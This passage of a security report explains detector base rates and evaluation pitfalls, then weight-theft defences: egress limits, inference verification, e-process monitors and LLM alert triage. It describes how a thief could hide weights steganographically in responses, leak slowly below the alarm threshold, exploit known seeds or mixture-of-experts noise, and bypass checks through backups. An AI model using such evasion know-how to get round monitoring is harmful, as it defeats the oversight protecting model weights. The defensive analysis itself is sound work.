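or about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the detector in the example achieves.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, contrary to what people had assumed. A later version of the paper (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the formula with a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

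One way to improve precision without a much better model is to score larger units. Suppose the ten million events come from 5,000 accounts, one of which an intruder controls. If the detector gives each account one score a day, with the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive rate, it raises about five false alerts and one true one, and precision increases to about 17%. The model has to judge each account's day as a whole. If it raised an alert whenever any of an account's 2,000 events looked odd, it would flag about 86% of innocent accounts every day.

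The company can also require two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, two detectors with false-positive rates of 0.1% will both raise a false alarm only one time in a million, while the joint detection rate falls only to 98%. Repeated checks on an inference server's output use the same principle. In practice, the errors of two behavioural detectors are rarely independent. For example, an engineer who starts a new project can trigger both detectors by reading unfamiliar files and contacting unfamiliar machines on the same morning.

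### Why published accuracy seldom carries over

Papers on intrusion detection often report accuracy of 99% or more. Accuracy is the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, so a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9999% accurate in the example above. This problem is harder to see in public datasets because attacks make up so much of them. After Zaro cleaned one popular dataset, about one record in six was an attack. On that dataset, a detector that caught every attack with a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 95%. At the base rate of one in a million, its precision would be about 0.01%.

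That dataset, CIC-IDS2017, comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and holds five days of staged network traffic. Each record, called a flow, summarizes one exchange between two machines using about 80 features computed by a program called CICFlowMeter. According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), later researchers found that the dataset's creators had implemented one denial-of-service attack incorrectly, that some labels were wrong, and that CICFlowMeter misinterpreted the basic protocol that carries most internet traffic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) also reports duplicated packets and incoherent timestamps. Researchers have since repaired or rewritten the program and produced corrected versions of the dataset.

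Corrected versions of a dataset do not make older results comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared how many records of each type various papers reported using, and no two papers' counts matched. Some authors had merged or dropped attack categories.

Leakage between training and test data inflates scores further. Zaro found that, even in a corrected release, about 385,000 of 2.1 million records, or 18%, were exact copies of others. If a researcher splits the records at random, many test records will have a copy in the training set. Removing the copies still leaves subtler leakage, because one attack produces thousands of nearly identical flows and a random split puts some of them in each set.

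These complaints have a long history. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) found a great deal of academic research but very few machine-learning detectors in real use. It argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds, because learning algorithms are better at recognising things like those they have seen than at finding something new, errors have far more serious consequences than in product recommendations, and normal network traffic varies enormously. The paper also described a semantic gap between a detector's report that something is unusual and the analyst's need to know whether it is an attack. Stanford teaching slides on the paper advise narrowing a detector's scope, combining events over suitable intervals, and giving the analyst context with each alert.

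*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) identifies ten pitfalls that lead researchers to overestimate performance, and finds them widespread in security research. The pitfalls include data snooping, in which information from the test data influences the detector, and comparing the detector with unsuitable baselines.

Zaro's experiment separates some of these effects. Zaro trained four supervised detectors, which learn from labelled attacks as well as harmless traffic: two built from decision trees (random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks. Zaro then retrained each detector six times, leaving out a whole family of attacks each time, such as port scans or password guessing, and measured how much of the missing family it caught. Zaro also trained an isolation forest and an autoencoder on harmless traffic alone. Zaro set every threshold to target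 a false-positive rate of 1% and averaged the results over five runs.

| Detector | Attack families seen in training | Attack families never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Isolation forest | (trains on no attacks) | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder | (trains on no attacks) | 4.6% |

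The two anomaly detectors did worst, although organizations usually buy such detectors to find unknown attacks. Zaro attributes this to the many odd but innocent events in harmless traffic, since an attack has to look stranger than 99% of harmless events to raise an alert. A popular summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not reflect this failure. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless event, so guessing gives 50%. The isolation forest had an AUC of 88% because most attacks scored higher than most harmless events, but few scored high enough to raise an alert.

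The averages also hide large chance differences between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, depending on which records it trained on. On a second dataset, from 2018, the tree-based detectors did better, at 83% and 71%, and the convolutional network again caught less than a third. The work is a single author's preprint on staged traffic, so the exact percentages mean little for an AI company. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in every model and run.

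### Re-evaluations of graph-based detectors

Graph detectors should do better because they use the connections between events. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) traces the field's shift from hand-written rules and statistics to graph neural networks. It says the newer systems detect attacks well, but it describes high false-positive rates and unactionable alerts as critical bottlenecks. Most studies test detectors on logs from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one team attacked computers while software recorded the activity on them.

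Part of the reported success came from labelling too many nodes as malicious. Bilot and Pasquier describe researchers who marked every node within two steps of an attack as malicious, or everything that descended from the first compromised process. They and their colleagues checked the recordings by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

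Moon and colleagues measured how much the scoring method can distort a detector's precision. The detector ThreaTrace raised 994 alerts on CADETS, a DARPA recording, and its published scoring method gives a precision of 94%. That method counts nodes labelled malicious as detected if they are near an alert, and it ignores false alerts near a labelled node. Only seven of the 994 alerts were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marks as malicious, which gives a precision of 0.7%.

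Orthrus and Velox did best in Bilot and Pasquier's own stricter evaluation. It scored detectors by attack detection precision, which is 1 when a detector finds every attack with no false alerts and falls to 0 when it finds attacks only among a great many false alerts. Both came close to 1 on CADETS, but Velox used much less time and memory, which led the researchers to ask whether graph neural networks were worth the extra time and memory they required.

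Moon and colleagues then found a flaw in how researchers had selected trained models. Training saves several snapshots of a detector, and the released code for Orthrus and Velox kept the one that scored best on the test data. An operator cannot do this because future attacks have no labels. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each detector on each of two recordings, CADETS and THEIA, and compared this method with keeping the final snapshot. With the final snapshot, the average score of Orthrus on CADETS fell from 0.53 to 0.28, and that of Velox on THEIA fell from 0.76 to 0.42. The ranking of the two systems did not change on either recording, so published comparisons may still help in choosing between detectors even where the scores are too high. Small design choices also had a large effect on scores, and a version of Velox that encodes file paths differently reached 1.00 on CADETS.

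*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) raises further doubts by comparing four learned detectors with a simple baseline, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. The study reserved the last period of each of four DARPA recordings for testing and set the learned detectors' thresholds on earlier harmless data. It then computed F1, which is high only when both precision and the share of attack processes found are high.

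The allowlist had the best average F1 on all four recordings. On CADETS, 88% of Velox's alerts were correct, but it found fewer than 1% of the attack processes, which may be enough to start an investigation but is little help in completing it. Learned models did poorly except on THEIA, where the study's own model, Theseus, had an F1 of 0.25 against the allowlist's 0.27, with far fewer false positives. A lower threshold would have raised Theseus's F1 to 0.62. In THEIA's logs, 87% of the descriptive fields were filled in, compared with 24% for CADETS. The study cannot prove that fuller logs caused the improvement, but the result is a reason for a company to record complete command lines and paths before paying for a more elaborate model. An allowlist alone would be a poor defence, since an intruder can do a lot of damage with programs that are already installed.

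In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five published graph detectors, with their default settings, on company data instead of staged exercises. The team, from Tsinghua University, Tencent and Peking University, used data from about 5,000 Windows machines and 10,000 Linux cloud servers. On two real attacks, one that mined cryptocurrency and one that stole information, the detectors' average AUC was 61% and 57% respectively, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When harmless activity changed often, three of the five flagged more than 23% of it, even though no attack was under way.

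The same study shows how differently detectors trade misses against false alarms. In a test on an isolated Windows machine with 44 malicious nodes, Orthrus found one on average and raised about three false alarms. Kairos, another graph detector, found 42 and raised 2,821. Detectors trained on one machine lost much of their accuracy on another, so a company may have to train separate models for different kinds of machine. The results on real attacks are probably too favorable, because the researchers found those attacks with a rule-based system, so the test omits any that rules would miss.

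None of these studies tested a detector on an AI training cluster. Their data come from staged networks, DARPA exercises, office machines and general cloud servers. An inference server or a data-processing worker should be easier to model than an office computer because it repeats a narrow set of actions. A research cluster is probably harder to model. Both of these are guesses, since no one has published measurements.

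### Drift, poisoned records and evasion

Drift is the gradual change of normal activity away from what a detector learned, and it can appear within days. Using a five-day recording, Zaro trained on the earlier part of each kind of traffic and tested on the later part. False-positive rates rose from the intended 1% to about 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of each process's activity had not appeared in earlier logs. In the DARPA data, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% new activity. On a real computer, only about 65% of processes did, and about a fifth had only new activity.

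Research workloads at an AI company presumably drift even faster. New training frameworks change which programs run, new models change the size of checkpoints, and deadlines change when people work. Xiao and colleagues traced false alarms to activity that is rare, activity that is new, and familiar activity whose meaning has changed. Their remedy cut the false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% and saved two-thirds of the manual work, though at ten million events a day, a 10% rate would still produce a million false alerts.

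Retraining on recent logs reduces drift but can cause the detector to classify an attack as normal. Xiao and colleagues warn that intruders may already be inside when a company first installs a detector, in which case their actions enter the training data as harmless. An insider poses the same problem. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google continued for almost a year, and a model of his account trained during that year would have included them in its baseline. Comparing each account with those of colleagues in the same role, as well as with its own past activity, makes this error less likely.

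An attacker can deliberately poison the detector's training data by making malicious activity look routine before the next retraining. Companies can limit the damage by excluding records with unresolved alerts from that data and by running an older copy of the detector beside the new one. If the older copy flags something that the new one does not, a person should find out what changed. This kind of poisoning does not weaken signature rules and canaries, because they do not depend on a learned model of normal activity.

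Evasion means disguising an attack so that an existing detector gives it a low score. Zaro found that moderately disguising familiar attacks had little effect, with detection staying above 90%, but that larger changes evaded one of the neural networks most of the time. Good results against disguised versions of familiar attacks do not show that a detector will catch new ones, because the same detectors missed between a quarter and three-quarters of undisguised, unfamiliar attacks.

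### A test protocol

A company can avoid most of these errors by testing a detector on its own telemetry before relying on it. The steps below combine the main precautions from the studies above. Moon and colleagues set out six reporting requirements that include many of the same precautions.

1. **Split the data by time.** Train on the oldest records, set the threshold on a later period, and test on the most recent one. The test period should include at least one change in research work, such as the start of a large training run. Nobody should use the test results to choose the model or the threshold.

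2. **Define a detection in advance.** Decide whether the unit is an event, a process or an account's day, and count an alert as correct only if that unit took part in the attack. Report separately how many attacks the detector noticed and how much of each attack it found.

3. **Replay attacks.** Have a security team carry out realistic intrusions on test machines, then merge the resulting records into the logs of the test period. The replays should include an unexplained read of the weights, a stolen researcher's credential, and at least one type of attack that played no part in building the detector. Machine names and clock times must match the surrounding logs, or the detector may simply recognise the replay. Twenty attacks give only a rough answer: if the detector catches 19, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

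4. **Measure false positives on enough data.** A detector that raises no false alerts in three million independent harmless events has, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate below one in a million. A busy company may collect that many in a morning, but one morning says nothing about drift, so the test should last several weeks.

5. **Train several copies.** Change the random starting point and the sample of training records, and report the worst copy as well as the average.

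6. **Compare with a simple rule.** Run an allowlist of known programs and paths on the same data. If the learned model does no better, the allowlist is cheaper and easier to explain.

7. **Count alerts per analyst per day.** Suppose three analysts can each investigate 30 alerts a day. With ten million events, the false-positive rate must stay below about nine in a million, and the company should set its threshold from that number. Language models that sort alerts may raise the limit, but the test still needs one. Moon and colleagues replayed one recording with a cap on the number of alerts and found that a cap of ten kept both attacks while a cap of five lost both. On another recording a cap of ten discarded the only two correct alerts, because earlier alerts had already filled the queue.

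## Detecting a copy of the weights as it leaves

An intruder who gets past the detectors on the weight store still has to move a very large file to a machine outside the company. The file's size helps hide the thief at the weight store, but it helps the defender at this stage because there are few legitimate reasons to send a terabyte out of the network.

### How long a copy takes

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to send it is the size *S* divided by the speed *r*:

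*t = S / r*

Copying a 1-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. In the earlier example, an intruder began copying at 10:00 and the company stopped the breach at 16:30. At 10 megabits per second, that intruder would have copied about 29 gigabytes, or 3% of the model.

Compression shortens these transfer times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times and cut a transfer from months to days, but they tested the 16-fold figure on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

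Slowing the transfer gives other detectors more time to find a thief, but does not stop the theft by itself. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table uses *p* = 1%.

| Speed available to the thief | Time to send 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
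| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99.9% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 91% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 39% |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 0.01% |

The last column depends heavily on *p*. Brown and colleagues assumed 0.1% a day because thieves would adjust their activity to stay hidden. At that rate, a thief who needs 93 days has a 91% chance of finishing. Google took 587 days to discover Linwei Ding's uploads. An intruder who stayed hidden that long could send a terabyte at under 0.2 megabits per second.

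### Egress limits and volume alarms

An egress limit uses network equipment to cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A volume alarm raises an alert when the total sent is unusually high, but does not restrict the traffic. Alarms are easier to introduce, but a thief can evade them by sending data out slowly. If a service normally sends 300 gigabytes a day and the total varies by 5%, an extra 15 gigabytes a day will not stand out, and a thief could send a terabyte in 67 days.

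Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use looks abnormal. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of the company. It also found that setting the limits helped with detection in general, because it had to work out where its data was going. The announcement included no figure for the limit, and the controls may have changed considerably since.

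A limit on outbound data has to cover all exits combined. If a company allowed each of 10,000 servers to send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controlled them all could send one ten-thousandth of a one-terabyte model from each and have the whole model in 80 seconds.

Any limit on total outgoing traffic has to leave enough capacity to serve customers. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users receive 300 gigabytes a day, an average of 28 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would cut off most of them, while a thief who took over all 28 could send a terabyte in a little over three days. Sending each user one image a day would raise the required capacity about fiftyfold, to 1.4 gigabits per second, and half an hour of speech would raise it about a thousandfold. Brown and colleagues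 therefore suggest producing images and speech on separate machines from the language model, so that the language model's link only has to carry text.

Defenders can further reduce the outgoing traffic that responses require by compressing the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to predict each response, so that only the unpredictable part needed many bits. With add-ons trained on particular subjects, this losslessly reduced chatbot responses to about 9% of their size as stored tokens. A company could compress each response inside the protected network and expand it outside, reducing the 300 gigabytes a day to 30 or less. Weights are generally much harder to compress than text, so a terabyte of them would then take more than a month to send, even if the thief used the entire connection.

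The same study tried a far tighter limit, in which the strong model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the response. Ten answers, or ten bits, helped the weaker model correct 23% to 72% of its mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that the strong model could solve. The weaker model could have made much of this gain alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% of its mistakes with the strong model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. The strong model also had the correct solutions to refer to, which it would not have when serving customers. Compressing ordinary responses looks closer to practical use, but the models at the two ends must compute exactly the same probabilities, and small numerical differences between machines can garble the text.

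### Checking responses against the model

When outbound traffic is tightly limited, the main way to get weights out through an inference server is in its responses to customers. A thief who controls the server can hide data in the responses by choosing among plausible words, which is a form of steganography, and an accomplice with an ordinary customer account can collect the text. Filters that look for long strings of digits, or for text to which a language model assigns low probability, catch crude attempts, but a careful thief can keep the responses fluent enough to pass.

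Inference verification tests whether a response could have come from the stated model and settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to weight theft. For each token, a language model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should give the same token every time, so anyone with all four can work out what the server should have sent.

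The check has four steps:

1. A gateway between the inference server and its customers logs each prompt and response, with the model version, settings and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of logged responses and loads a trusted copy of the model.
3. It runs the model over the prompt and the recorded response together, and at each position checks whether the seed would have selected the recorded token.
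4. Security staff investigate responses with mismatches that chance does not readily explain.

Step 3 takes less computing time than generating the response did. The server had to generate tokens one at a time, but the verifier already has the text and can process every position at once, with roughly three to five times the throughput. The sample can also be small. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

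Honest servers produce mismatches too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on how busy the machine is. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one wins. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, this could happen at only about 2% of positions. They therefore score each token by its likelihood under the fixed seed,

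*L(t) = Pr[Sample(p, σ) = t]*

where *σ* is the seed and *p* is the model's list of probabilities, including small numerical errors. A token that loses a near tie has a fairly high *L*. A token that no plausible rounding error could have selected has an *L* close to zero, and the verifier flags it.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game between a thief and a checking rule called the warden. The thief consists of a sender inside the server and a receiver outside it.

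1. The sender and receiver agree on any code they like.
2. The experimenter draws a random string *X* of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed *σ*.
3. The sender sees both and writes a response of at most *ℓ* tokens.
4. The warden checks the response against the seed. If the warden flags it, the thief loses.
5. The receiver reads the response and tries to reconstruct *X*. The thief wins only if every bit is right.

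A pure guess wins with probability 2^(−*n*). A warden is *(α, ε)*-exfiltration secure if it meets two conditions:

*Pr[warden flags an honest response] ≤ α*

*Pr[thief wins] − 2^(−n) ≤ ε*

The second condition must hold for every thief with realistic computing power.

The most general bound comes from counting. Suppose the warden accepts a response only if its probability under the fixed seed is at least 2^(−*ℓr*), where *r* is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(*ℓr*) responses can qualify. A thief who must avoid flags has only that many different messages to send, which gives

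*ε ≤ (2^(ℓr) − 1) / 2^n*

For example, with 500 tokens and an *r* of 0.1, the thief has at most 2^50 acceptable responses. If *X* is 60 bits long, the chance of success is about one in a thousand. Sending a whole model without being flagged would take at least *n/r* tokens. This holds even if the receiver knows the seed. The theorem does not help with false alarms, however, because its formula for *α* exceeds 1 at any useful threshold. The false-positive rate has to be measured.

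Keeping the seed from the receiver allows a tighter bound. Suppose that each position offers *q* acceptable tokens with probability *p*, and otherwise only one. The thief can then send at most

*r = (p + δ) log₂ q*

bits per token, where *δ* is a small margin, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the response gets longer. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, this is slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. A server free to send any token could convey about 16. The bound requires a seed longer than the response, random numbers that depend on the tokens already chosen, and a time limit that stops the sender from trying many alternatives. The 2% figure also comes from ordinary prompts, and a thief might find prompts that produce more near ties.

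A third bound applies if the server must also ask a trusted system for the random numbers one token at a time:

*r = log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)*

Here *h* is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event. Rinberg and colleagues present this bound as their strongest result, but for the same values of *p* and *q* it gives 0.86 bits per token. That is about forty times looser than the bound it is supposed to improve on, so the printed formula probably contains an error.

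### Measured leakage and its assumptions

To measure the worst case, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated responses of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. At each position they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept. The thief could convey at most one bit at a position with two acceptable tokens and no information at a position with only one.

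The likelihood score alone did not work well enough, because about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added the token's rank when the model's possible tokens are ordered by probability. They call a low-scoring token suspicious if it ranks near the top and dangerous if it does not. If only the top eight ranks count as near the top, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

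On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combined test held the leak below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. If other detectors have a 1% chance of discovering the thief each day, the thief's chance of escaping notice falls from 99% to 13%. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1%, it falls only from 99.9% to 82%.

The paper gives the false-positive rate per token both as below 10^(−2), or 1%, and as 10^(−2)%, or 0.01%. In honest responses of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would flag an average of five tokens per response, while a 0.01% rate would flag at least one token in about 5% of responses. If staff on a busy service investigated every flagged token, even the lower rate would run into the base-rate problem.

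The protection also depends on several conditions:

- The verification server runs honest code and cannot itself serve as an exit. It can be almost completely cut off from other networks, since it only has to report a verdict.
- The gateway logs every outgoing message correctly, nobody can alter the log afterwards, and every response matches a customer's request.
- The thief cannot predict which responses the verifier will check.
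- The thief cannot choose the seeds. Otherwise the thief could encode data in that choice and send responses that match their seeds perfectly. The paper is inconsistent here, since its main threat model allows outside attackers to control seeds while an appendix rules this out.
- The server has no side channel, such as small delays between tokens that spell out a message.

The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft token, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from.

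Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights, according to a progress log that runs into October 2026. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. This suggests the signing works, but it is little evidence of how well the prototype would detect theft of the weights.

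### Checking continuously without a flood of false alarms

A score for each token leaves open when to raise an alert. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each response and the responses are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 250 responses is

*1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92*

or 92%. A company could bring this down to 1% by allowing each response a false-alarm chance of only 0.004%, but the test would then miss weak signals. It would also cover only those 250 responses, and a busy service sends that many almost immediately.

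Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that staff may check as often as they like. Formally, an e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers *M₀, M₁, M₂, …*, each computed from the data so far, such that

*E[M_τ] ≤ 1*

whenever there is no attack. Here *τ* is any stopping time, meaning any rule for when to stop that uses only what has already happened. *M* resembles the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that an attack is under way. If the traffic is harmless, the bets are fair or worse, and no choice of when to quit makes them profitable on average.

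Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

*Pr[M_J ≥ 1/α for any J] ≤ α*

To see why, suppose the gambler quits when *M* reaches 1/*α*. The average of *M* is then at least 1/*α* times the probability of reaching 1/*α*, because *M* is never negative. The average also cannot exceed 1, so that probability is at most *α*. With *α* = 0.005, the company raises an alert when *M* reaches 200, and harmless traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of triggering one, however long the monitoring lasts.

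Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues base the monitor's bets on the margin, the gap between the two leading tokens after the software has added the seed's random numbers. Rounding errors mostly change which token leads when the margin is tiny, so a mismatch at a wide margin is harder to attribute to rounding. Betting on whether a response contains any mismatch would work poorly, since between 41% and 87% of harmless responses contained one, depending on the model. The monitor instead runs seven bets at once, each on whether the response has a mismatch above a different margin, and averages the results.

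After each response, a bet multiplies its evidence by

*1 + λ(A − q)*

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, *q* is an upper estimate of how often it occurs in harmless traffic, and *λ* is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier responses only. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. An event multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and its absence halves it. If events really do occur 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Four events in a row would take it from 1 to about 915.

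The estimate *q* comes from a sample and might be too low by chance. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the seven estimates high enough that the chance of any being too low is at most 0.5%, which brings the overall limit on false alarms to 1%. But they used only 125 responses for this step, so even an event that never occurred in the sample gets a *q* of almost 6%. A larger sample might let the monitor detect slower thefts.

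### Where continuous checking worked and where it failed

The experiment used four open models and two kinds of thief. The first could not see the seed, so it could not tell which mismatches would look benign. The second knew the seed and hid data only in near ties. For each model and setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses at random, with replacement, from one pool of 250. The table shows the share of streams that raised an alarm and, for the thief who knew the seed, the rate of theft in bits per token.

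| Model | Seed unknown (median responses to alarm) | Seed known, slow | Seed known, medium | Seed known, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% (6) | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% (9) | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% (10) | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% (14) | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

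The monitor raised no alarms on harmless streams and caught every thief who lacked the seed, usually within 15 responses. When the thief knew the seed, it caught the theft on two models at the higher rates and almost never on the other two. Keeping the seed away from the inference server therefore makes a large difference.

The two difficult models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny rounding difference may change which parts they use, and this can affect the result more than the rounding itself. These two models had about three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token as the other two, some of them at wide margins, which made the theft easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, because the models also differ in family and software.

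For comparison, they turned the rule from Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token. It missed every thief who lacked the seed, because those thieves chose tokens near the top of the model's ranking, and it raised a false alarm on almost every harmless stream. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine scores over time, so these results show the weakness of one simple alarm policy and do not undermine the limit on leakage.

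The absence of false alarms in the 1,000 streams is also weak evidence about a new service, because the streams reshuffle the same 250 responses. The 1% limit comes from the mathematics, which assumes that later traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, with the same mix of prompts, model, hardware and software. A product launch, a software update or a thief who chooses unusual prompts can break that assumption. Like any anomaly detector, the monitor also has to be calibrated on traffic from a period without an intruder. The limit applies to each monitor separately, so a company that ran 1,000 of them should be prepared for up to ten false alarms over their lifetimes.

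The missed thefts were very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte needs about 260 trillion tokens. A service that sends 300 gigabytes of text a day produces roughly 75 billion tokens, so the thief would need to use every response for almost ten years. A small secret would take far less time, since a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or seventeen responses of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent the theft of such small secrets.

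### Thefts that never pass through the exit

An employee who copies the weights to a removable drive bypasses all these checks, because nothing crosses the network's edge. Copying a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues exclude such insiders from their analysis. Preventing this theft depends on locked ports, physical searches and rules requiring two people to approve access to the weights.

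Backups are a second gap. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then needs only the key from the main one. The large file never passes through the inference server, and the key is small enough to send out through the channel that continuous checking leaves open. Egress limits help only if they also cover the backup system, and the keys need separate protection.

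Weights can also leave through developers' accounts. A build machine or a training job with valid credentials can upload a checkpoint to outside storage. Inference verification will not detect the upload because it involves no customer response. An egress limit can slow the upload if the limit covers that machine, and a canary in a decoy model file may reveal a thief who searches widely.

If a stolen copy turns up, a watermark in the weights can help trace it. Brown and colleagues hid 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record where and when a company had deployed that copy. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model further. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

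## Sorting and investigating alerts with language models

When a detector raises an alert, staff have to find out whether the attack is real, and they often cannot keep up. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a triage system built from several language models, cites the breach of the US retailer Target, where warnings from security products were lost among many other alerts.

Software has helped to sort alerts for years. AACT, an earlier system that *CORTEX* mentions, closes harmless alerts by imitating what analysts did in the past. A language model can also decide, partway through an investigation, what else to look up. Earlier automation lacked this ability, according to Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. (SOC is short for security operations centre, the team that handles alerts.)

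### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that at 02:14 a data-processing worker reads the file that holds its own account's access token. The detector marks the alert as low severity, because workers also do this after a restart. A triage system could handle it in seven steps:

1. Gather context. Ordinary software looks up the same facts for every alert: what the machine does, which account it uses, who owns it, and when someone last updated it. This worker converts uploaded datasets, and its last update was nine days ago.
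2. Query the logs. The model chooses the searches, while fixed rules restrict it to read-only tools and a maximum number of queries. It finds that at 02:16 the worker contacted a text-sharing site that no worker had contacted before. It then looks up the worker's account in the cluster's control log and finds that at 02:21 the account started a privileged process, a container with control over the underlying machine.
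3. Join related signals. A fixed rule groups alerts from the same machine within an hour. That rule misses the privileged process, because the control log lists it under the account and not the machine. The model makes the connection.
4. Judge whether the alert is real. The model proposes a verdict and cites records for it. A fixed rule sets the evidence each verdict needs.
5. Set the severity. A table written by staff gives a minimum for each kind of event, and a privileged container started by a worker's account is at least "high". The model may raise the severity but not lower it.
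6. Write up the evidence. The model drafts a timeline, and ordinary software checks that every record it cites exists.
7. Decide whether to wake someone. A fixed rule pages the analyst on call for any alert rated high or above. The company should also test that pages get through, as a missed page at Hugging Face in July 2026 made plain.

Companies and researchers disagree about how much to leave to the model. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a workflow that coordinates several models in a set structure and is deliberately not fully autonomous. Anthropic gives its triage system, CLUE, more freedom. Its security team considered scripting each step, but saw that a model with tools and a goal sometimes took a route staff would not have prescribed and found context they would have missed.

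### Why three weak signals can be serious together

Probability theory explains why the three events matter more together. Start with the odds *O* that a given worker is under attack in a given hour. Each signal has a likelihood ratio *L*, which is its probability during an attack divided by its probability in a harmless hour. If the signals are independent, the new odds are

*O′ = O × L₁ × L₂ × L₃*

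The table uses invented values and starting odds of 1 to 100,000.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Credential read | 50 | 1 to 2,000 |
| New outbound address | 20 | 1 to 5,000 |
| Privileged process | 200 | 1 to 500 |
| All three | 200,000 | 2 to 1 |

Nobody would wake an analyst for odds of 1 to 500, but 2 to 1 means a 67% chance of an attack.

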